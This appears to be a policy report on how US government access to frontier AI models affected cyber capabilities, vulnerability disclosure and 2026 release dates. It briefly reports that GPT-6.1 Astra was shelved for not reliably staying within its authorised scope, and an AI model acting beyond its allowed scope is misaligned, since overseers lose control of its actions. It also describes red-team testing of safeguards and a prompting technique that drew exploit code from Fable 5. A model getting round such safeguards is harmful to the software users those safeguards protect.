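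The Zero Energy result is harder to attribute to chance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five-hour run was the fastest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both median costs are lower than what a skilled human would charge for a week's work.

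### What a test network lacks

On a well-defended network, security staff watch for alerts, disconnect suspect machines and change stolen passwords. The Last Ones has no such staff, and models are not penalised there for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal services more easily than intended, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

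Other differences made the test harder than real life. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Haigh also cautioned that the test does not show a model could evade a capable security team.

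Intelligence agencies usually want to stay inside a network unnoticed for months, so evasion matters a great deal to them. The security company Irregular tested evasion while working with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for Sol. If those tasks are a fair guide, Astra is much better at getting in but no better at staying hidden. It would then be more useful to a military unit that has to disable a system only once than to spies.

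These tests mostly measure a model working alone, whereas a cyber unit would use it alongside experienced people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a more suitable design, a randomised trial in which half of the 157 participants had AI tools. But RAND was studying lower-skilled attackers, and the trial ended before Mythos appeared. A similar trial with professionals and current models would provide much better evidence of what the NSA could gain.

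### OpenAI's "Critical" label

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

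OpenAI's evidence included expert tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its "Elite" challenges. Both findings can be true if the testers meant different things by "hardened". One browser and one operating system are too few to count as "many" systems, so the published evidence does not fully establish the first condition. The later Zero Energy result supports the second condition, although the target was a simulation.

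OpenAI both wrote this threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it, and a company that sells cyber tools may want to be seen as powerful. But the label also had a drawback for OpenAI, which says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The label has no legal force under Executive Order 14409, which has the NSA director decide through classified tests which models count as covered frontier models.

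### Who receives the strongest cyber models

Anthropic ran its limited preview of Mythos as *Project Glasswing*, so that partners such as Microsoft could fix widely used software before attackers had similar tools. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of a meeting at Microsoft in mid-May. In April, Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, and it was finding flaws faster than engineers could fix them. A manager told the engineers to treat 31 May as the date by which the rest of the world would have caught up.

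Under its *Daybreak* programme, OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a version called Daybreak Blue. Other customers get stricter safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds separate filters and monitoring because the model doesn't refuse every such request.

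Much less is public about military users. NSA officials were impressed by Mythos's ability to find and exploit flaws, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Business Standard. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber work, whereas OpenAI's Pentagon deal did not cover the NSA. There seems to be no public account of which frontier models US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations, uses for attack.

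### Many more flaws, few of them exploited

Defenders are finding far more vulnerabilities than before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, compared with about a hundred in a normal month, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Business Standard reports that a Chrome update in July fixed 433 flaws, 401 of them reported by Google's own staff, compared with 11 flaws in the equivalent update a year earlier. Smaller organisations can also use the models to find flaws in their own systems. When AISI used several frontier models to check its systems, each model found something worth patching.

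Attacks have grown much less. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers observed attackers exploiting only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. But they counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase by the summer. The two lists use different criteria, and both miss undetected attacks, which are the kind a good intelligence agency would carry out.

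By December, the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, The Jakarta Post reports. But in October Jay Gazlay, a vulnerability manager at CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said that attackers were "still just walking in by the tools they know how to use". He added in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* that organisations can safely ignore most vulnerabilities. If he is right, counting the flaws these models find overstates both their danger and their benefit, and which flaws someone can use matters more than how many there are.

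### The clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

If 20 organisations use similar models to scan the same program, its maker may receive 20 reports of one flaw and miss a worse one. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for this problem within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the clearinghouse is to coordinate software scanning, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

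The government launched the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle cannot order companies to fix them. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

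Reports enter through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff coordinate disclosure with software makers. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the team has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". Alex Stamos, a security executive, thought the private sector was already doing the job. Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security firm, thought the government would be more useful telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them.

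Lorenc's suggestion seems the most promising. Software makers can find flaws themselves, but they know less than intelligence agencies about which ones foreign hackers are likely to use. But companies may hesitate to share such information. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) said in July that the main legal protections for sharing it would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them.

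The government does not appear to have published any results for Gold Eagle, such as the number of flaws received, duplicates removed or patches sped up. In late October Gazlay said that the programme was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. Moussouris had asked in August for a baseline for judging the programme, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

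The United States has long searched for zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, and used them to spy or to disrupt adversaries. But *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) explains that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some of them because they were so dangerous. The government decides whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the White House's 2017 charter for the process, agencies with an interest in a flaw consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and what intelligence it could provide. They then either tell the maker or withhold the flaw for a while.

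Officials can do this for a modest number of flaws. Palo Alto Networks' researchers found 14,090 in two months with an automated system called NOVA. If a board spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 2,350 hours, more than a full working year. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the coming large increase in discovered flaws. The simplest change would probably be to disclose flaws by default and have the board meet only when an agency wanted an exception.

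Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, argues that the flood of newly discovered flaws also makes a stored flaw less valuable, because someone else is more likely to find and fix it. A secret flaw in Chrome, for example, is presumably harder to keep when Google fixes hundreds at a time.

But replacements are also getting cheaper. A November instalment of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reports that OpenAI pointed an unreleased model at Linux, the free operating system, and got 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million. OpenAI is reporting those flaws, but an intelligence agency could run the same search and keep the flaws secret. Agencies may therefore move from a small collection of flaws that last for years to a larger one that they constantly renew. The present process is poorly suited to such a collection, because a flaw that is useful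 for only six weeks could become useless before the board decides.

It is also unclear how the process fits with Gold Eagle. The executive order does not mention the process, although the NSA helps with the clearinghouse. When a company reports a flaw there, the NSA could learn about it before a patch exists. The agency couldn't keep the flaw secret for long, because the company wants it fixed, but the NSA might use the flaw in the meantime.

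### A head start or a bigger secret stock?

Supporters of early government access say it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally good models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* indicates how long that time might be. It found that the best models anyone can download and run performed like the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Foreign governments may be closer. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China already has similar models or is expected to within a year. If it already has them, defenders have no head start against it.

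Critics can object that an agency with early access to a model may keep the software flaws it finds secret. Keeping them secret also leaves its own country's hospitals and banks exposed, and outsiders can't check how many flaws it holds. But a secret flaw can have military value, for example if it lets a commander switch off an air-defence radar instead of bombing it.

Suppose an agency gets a model early and finds 1,000 flaws in common software. It discloses 900 and keeps 100 secret. The software makers write patches at once, and everyone has installed them after 55 days. Attackers get a similar model after 120 days and find half of the same flaws, including 50 of the 100 that are still unpatched.

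More generally, let N be the number of flaws, d the share that the agency discloses and r the share that attackers later find. If patching finishes before attackers get the model, they find r × N × (1 − d) open flaws. If it doesn't, and users install all the patches only on the last day, attackers find r × N, the same number as with no head start. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

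| Head start | Share disclosed | Patching | Flaws still open | Open flaws that attackers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% | Done in 55 days | 100 | 50 |
| 120 days | 50% | Done in 55 days | 500 | 250 |
| 30 days | 90% | Done in 55 days | 1,000 | 500 |
| 120 days | 90% | Makers release 5 patches a day, each installed 55 days later | 675 | About 338 |

Slow patching does more harm in this example than the agency's secrecy. With five patches a day, users have closed only 325 flaws by the time the attackers arrive. The Microsoft meeting suggests that slow patching is a realistic worry. A 30-day head start makes no difference here, though in reality some users would install patches early and be safe. The executive order also provides for at most 30 days of government access before other trusted partners receive a model, so much of the benefit has to come from what those partners do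 afterwards.

The weakest assumption is that attackers find half of the same flaws. When Palo Alto Networks compared NOVA's 14,090 findings with public records, only 85 (0.6%) matched. At that rate, attackers would find fewer than one of the 100 kept flaws, so the agency's secrecy would add almost no risk and early patching would matter much less. But public records leave out flaws that others have found and kept secret, so the true overlap is probably higher. Outsiders also cannot check the company's count, because it has not named the affected projects.

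Most of the head start would exist without the NSA, because software makers write the patches and Microsoft got Mythos directly from Anthropic before the executive order. Government access helps with software that only the government can examine, such as programs on classified networks. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations would struggle to get the tools alone.

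The government could keep these benefits and answer most of the objection by requiring agencies to disclose every flaw they find through pre-release access. The NSA could still use models it buys to look for flaws to keep secret. It would lose a few months' lead, and perhaps more if the versions it could buy refused that kind of work.

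## By what routes can government access change a release date?

A company can give the government a head start by showing it a model earlier than planned, which does not delay the public release, or by releasing the model to the public later. Of the routes to a later release, only section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has published rules. Officials also used an informal request and export controls that month, before they had finished writing the order's procedure.

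### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the DoD (acting through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to create a test and a procedure.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a threshold becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA, among others. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

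Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* points out that earlier US thresholds relied on computing power. The new threshold depends on how well a model can hack. A company can estimate computing power before training starts, but it has to test a model to measure its hacking ability, so it may find out late that it needs to plan for government access. The law firm Ropes & Gray says developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the criteria are classified. The order tells officials to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

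The procedure is a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

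Under Section 3(c) of the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A company could ignore the framework without violating the order. The order also sets no standard that a model must meet before release and gives officials no power to refuse a release.

But the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, preserves the powers that other laws give agencies, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export-control law. It did so ten days after Trump signed the order.

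### Where the 30 days fall

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, and public release comes later still. Some news reports described the 30 days as a wait before public release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* calls the window "pre-public access". The table shows the order's sequence, with invented dates for a company that plans to release its model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027.

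| Stage | What happens | Time limit in the order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | The company asks whether its model is covered, and the NSA director decides | None | Before 30 January |
| Government access | Officials test a covered model | Up to 30 days | 30 January to 1 March |
| Choice of partners | The company and the government agree on a list | None | By 1 March |
| Trusted-partner access | Selected organisations use the model | None | 1 March to 12 April |
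| Public release | The company opens the model to ordinary customers | None, and no permission required | 12 April |

In this example, the 30 days of government access begin 72 days before public release. Six months of exclusive access for the trusted partners would also be consistent with the order.

The determination could also take time. Measuring how well a model hacks requires running it, and the benchmark is secret, so the government may need some access before the 30 days begin. A company can avoid much of this delay by asking for the determination early, while it is still developing the model. It can also do its own final tests during the 30 days, so the government stage adds no delay if those tests would have taken a month anyway.

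The partner stage could be much longer, but some companies already had one. On the day of the order, Anthropic announced it was expanding its limited preview of Mythos to about 200 organisations, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. A company might therefore choose a long partner stage even if the government did not ask for one.

The government's role in choosing the partners is newer. According to Mondaq, the order has no criteria for the choice and no procedure for settling disagreements. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). His concern is reasonable after the department's treatment of Anthropic, but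 there is no public evidence that officials have used the choice of partners this way.

### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

The administration considered much stricter versions first. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) says some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Vetting was already voluntary in the draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May, but that draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model.

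Trump cancelled the signing hours beforehand. Lennett reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over China. According to the lobbying firm BGR, some in the industry wanted a 14-day window; the signed order set it at 30 days.

BGR found only one other notable difference between the May draft and the signed order, a larger role for the commerce secretary. The draft's 90-day period also came before release to trusted partners. Cutting it therefore shortened the government's window by up to 60 days, but apparently did not limit the partner stage. A company worried about delay might have gained more from a limit on that stage, or from a deadline for the NSA director's decision.

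Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had won on timing but lost overall, because Trump signed nearly the same document. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme's voluntary character a "continuing fiction". Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite complaint, that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Sanders has the better case if companies feel free to refuse, while Thierer's depends on whether refusing would bring some other penalty.

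### The unpublished framework

The order outlines the framework but leaves the working rules to a separate document. On 3 August a White House official said the document had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official would not release the document, and said that its being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

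The next day, officials reviewed the framework with a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies outside the process could not see it and that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the framework covers only models whose developers keep the code private. If so, it could delay a closed American model but would not apply to a freely downloadable Chinese one.

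CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret. By then the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis. The government replied on 30 October that it would release none of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

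One of the records is a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national-security information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the government classified the document later or parts of it were already classified.

The government describes twenty-eight of the other records as messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The partners' names come from confidential customer lists that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had received. It seems that companies propose customers and officials approve them, so the government probably does more than advise. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks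 before they had a finished framework. They sent one message every three days on average, so they may have approved partners in batches, although the messages could also concern several labs and models.

As far as public reports show, the White House had still not published the framework by early December. It had meanwhile added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the signatories promised internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A bad audit could lead a company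 to postpone a model, but that delay would come from the company's own controls, not government access.

### Voluntary testing before the order

Governments had tested models by agreement well before June 2026. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. That division later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Italian site TecnoAndroid reports, in *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, that the center's teams examine unreleased models with safeguards reduced or removed. Such tests show what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's models in a similar way.

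The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The American centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned a few months later, and there was still no permanent head in November. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, while the British institute still publishes results on new models.

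A tester like this can delay a release only if the company decides to wait for the results or act on them. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose their own early customers, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Greek site Reporter.gr. Under the new procedure, a company may also wait for officials to approve its customers, even if the tests find no problems.

A short-staffed testing agency could also delay releases if companies came to rely on its verdict. TecnoAndroid warns that a broad definition of covered models could overwhelm agencies that have already lost staff to budget cuts. The NSA is far larger than the Commerce Department's centre, but nobody outside the agency knows how many people it has assigned to the benchmark.

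### Routes outside the order

The table lists routes by which dealings with the government could change a public release date. Routes with no known case are only possibilities. Companies seldom explain their internal schedules, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that a route has never changed a release date.

| Route | Likely effect on public release | Public case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and partner approval under section 3 | Later | Officials have approved partners; any delay is uncertain |
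| Informal request | Later | June 2026 |
| Export controls | Later, or withdrawal after release | June 2026 |
| Safeguards added after a government finding | Later | Summer 2026, after export controls |
| Staff or computing power moved to military work | Later | None known |
| Government clearance that lowers legal risk | Earlier | None known |
| Faults found sooner | Earlier | None known |
| Defence revenue | Earlier | None known |

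*An informal request* needs no legal power. In late June OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners vetted by the government, without any public order, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). This is an advocate's brief, but it relies on a CNBC report for this claim. A request leaves no formal decision that a company or customer could challenge in court. It can also be hard to refuse, because officials could use stronger measures.

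*Export controls* are one of those tools. They restrict the transfer of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend two models worldwide. Protect Democracy argues that the government had never used this authority for a comparable purpose. A company that cannot quickly tell an online model's foreign users from its American ones may have to switch the model off for everyone. An export-control directive is binding, unlike the framework, and the order does not limit how long a directive can last.

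A White House official told CNBC in July that cooperation with the government is voluntary and that companies still decide the timing and extent of their releases, as Reporter.gr reports. This matches the text of section 3 but not the export-control directive, under which Anthropic could not lawfully have kept its models available on the same terms. The official's statement is technically true of informal requests, but a company that has just seen what happened to a competitor may not feel free to refuse one.

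*Added safeguards* can delay a release when government testers find a weakness, such as a way around the model's refusals, and the company holds the model back to fix it. A new filter might take days, while retraining the model could take weeks. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of the two suspended models before customers got them back. The government had already restricted those models, so the case does not show how often companies postpone a release on their own after a voluntary test.

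*Moving staff or computing power to military work* could delay a release even if the government only buys access to models and does not preview them. A few engineers working alongside military staff, as OpenAI's amended contract allows, are unlikely to hold up a lab with thousands of employees, unless the same engineers build safeguards for the next public model. Moving computing power would matter more, because a lab that reserved many of its chips for a classified network would have fewer for training and for serving customers. No lab is known to have postponed a public model for either reason.

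### How access could bring a release forward

A cautious company might release a model sooner if the government had already examined it. Officials who have tested a model for a month and raised no objection are less likely to impose export controls on the day it comes out. But section 3 gives no immunity from lawsuits or prosecution, and under section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The lack of objection would only be informal reassurance, and officials could change their minds.

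According to TecnoAndroid, Protect Democracy's lawsuit raises the possibility that officials would give quick reviews to companies the White House likes and slow ones to the rest. Secret rules would make this favouritism hard to detect, but there is no public example of it.

Government testers could also find a serious fault earlier than the company would have. Suppose a company would find a flaw in the sixth week of its own tests and need two weeks to repair it. If the NSA found the flaw in the second week, the company could finish the repair by the fourth week and release the model up to two weeks sooner. This is most plausible for hacking, where the agency has knowledge that the labs lack. The agency couldn't save time this way if it received the model only after the company had finished testing.

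Defence revenue could pay for more chips and researchers, but contracts like those of 2025 are too small to matter much to the largest labs. A young company such as Reflection could gain more from a contract of that size.

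## How long were public releases held up in 2026, and by whom?

The US government kept two frontier models from the public in 2026, one for 19 days and the other for 13. In June, export controls from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers before releasing it to everyone. Companies also chose to wait, sometimes for much longer. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and took about nine weeks to offer the public a model of similar ability.

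GPT-5.6's launch was delayed, whereas Fable 5 was withdrawn after its release. Adding the two figures together would be misleading, because nothing suggests that the government delayed Fable 5's launch.

Most of the dates in the table come from company statements, including Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported the public release of GPT-5.6, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes who got Astra first. Reuters covered Opus 5.5 and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) covers Argon. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, published a score for Opus 5 on 24 July.

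| Model | Announcement | Limited release | Public release | Days between | Who caused the wait | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April | Early April | None, but Fable 5 followed on 9 June | About 63 | Anthropic | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Harris and Cho; Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | None | 9 June; offline 12 June to 1 July | 0 before launch, 19 offline | Commerce Department | National security; a way around its safeguards | Anthropic |
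| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 9 June; offline 12 to 26 June | None | At least 14 offline | Commerce Department | Same order as Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | Two White House offices and the commerce secretary | Security | OpenAI; Quartz |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | None reported | July | None reported | Nobody, as far as is known | – | ARC Prize Foundation |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August (risk warning) | 3 September | Planned for the following days | 27 from warning to limited release | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards for a model at its Critical cyber level | Semafor; OpenAI |
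| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | None reported | 22 September | 0 | Nobody, as far as is known | – | Reuters |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | None | Shelved | No end date | OpenAI | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Reuters |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 30 September | Not established | Not established | Google, apparently | Not established | Business Today |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Private preview | 9 November | 0 from announcement | Nobody, as far as is known | – | Anthropic |

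### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic opened Fable 5 to all its customers and gave Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that pass questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had set the classifiers to catch some harmless questions too, accepting that this would sometimes annoy customers, so that it could release the model safely and sooner.

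The US government had already had a chance to test these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organisations in the weeks before launch, and that testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked capabilities, although AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. The testing doesn't seem to have delayed the launch, but it also didn't guarantee that Anthropic could keep the model on the market.

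At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone. Its other models stayed online. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but did not describe the problem in any detail.

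The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

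Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result had some outside support. Alex Stamos, the security executive, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after Anthropic improved them. The government has not published its reasoning, so officials may have known something that was not in Amazon's report. On the public evidence, the report justified a closer look at Fable 5, but not a ban that was bound to shut the model down worldwide.

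On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", and the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Some customers therefore regained Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, before the model meant for the public returned. That order makes some sense, because officials could check a short list of cyber defenders but not everyone with a Claude account. Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting on 30 June.

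The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. It dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* notes that service returned the next day, but only on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, though Anthropic promised to reconnect them as quickly as possible.

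Press accounts of the outage's length range from two weeks, in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, to roughly three. Direct customers had no access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July, 19 of the first 22 days after its launch. Anthropic had planned to include the model in subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, so subscribers also lost most of that introductory period. After the relaunch, Anthropic included Fable 5 for another week, for up to half of subscribers' weekly usage.

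Anthropic made two lasting changes to get the model back. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also gave the government a larger role in later launches by promising designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. Those partners will be able to test a model and its safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff and use of its computing power.

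### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Fable 5 went offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source as saying that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

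Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. He told his staff the same day that the first release would be a limited preview because the government had asked for one, according to The Information. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said Lutnick warned Altman not to release it publicly without that approval. Both accounts can be true, but a warning would have been hard to ignore because Lutnick's department had just shut down a rival's product.

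The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 customers. OpenAI said it had shared their names with the government, but O'Brien reports that the administration had approved them, which would have given officials much more influence. Altman's comment on X fits O'Brien's account better. According to TechCentral, he wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

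The source told Axios that the administration was concerned that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Quartz reported that OpenAI also considered the model on par with Mythos 5. OpenAI's public assessment was milder. In its tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI rated the model below the Critical level in cybersecurity under its own rules.

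OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz. In practice, OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, although *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official later denied to CNBC that the government approves releases.

The preview lasted 13 days, and the government may not have caused all of that delay. OpenAI said it started with a small group at the government's request. But it also gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, and said it would use the preview to check whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Some outsiders had been trying the model for much longer. The chief executive of MagicPath, an AI company, wrote that he had tested it "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch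 imminent* (2026). Altman had told staff on 25 June that he hoped for a public release a "couple of weeks later". The release came almost exactly two weeks after that, so OpenAI and the government may have had a rough timetable from the start.

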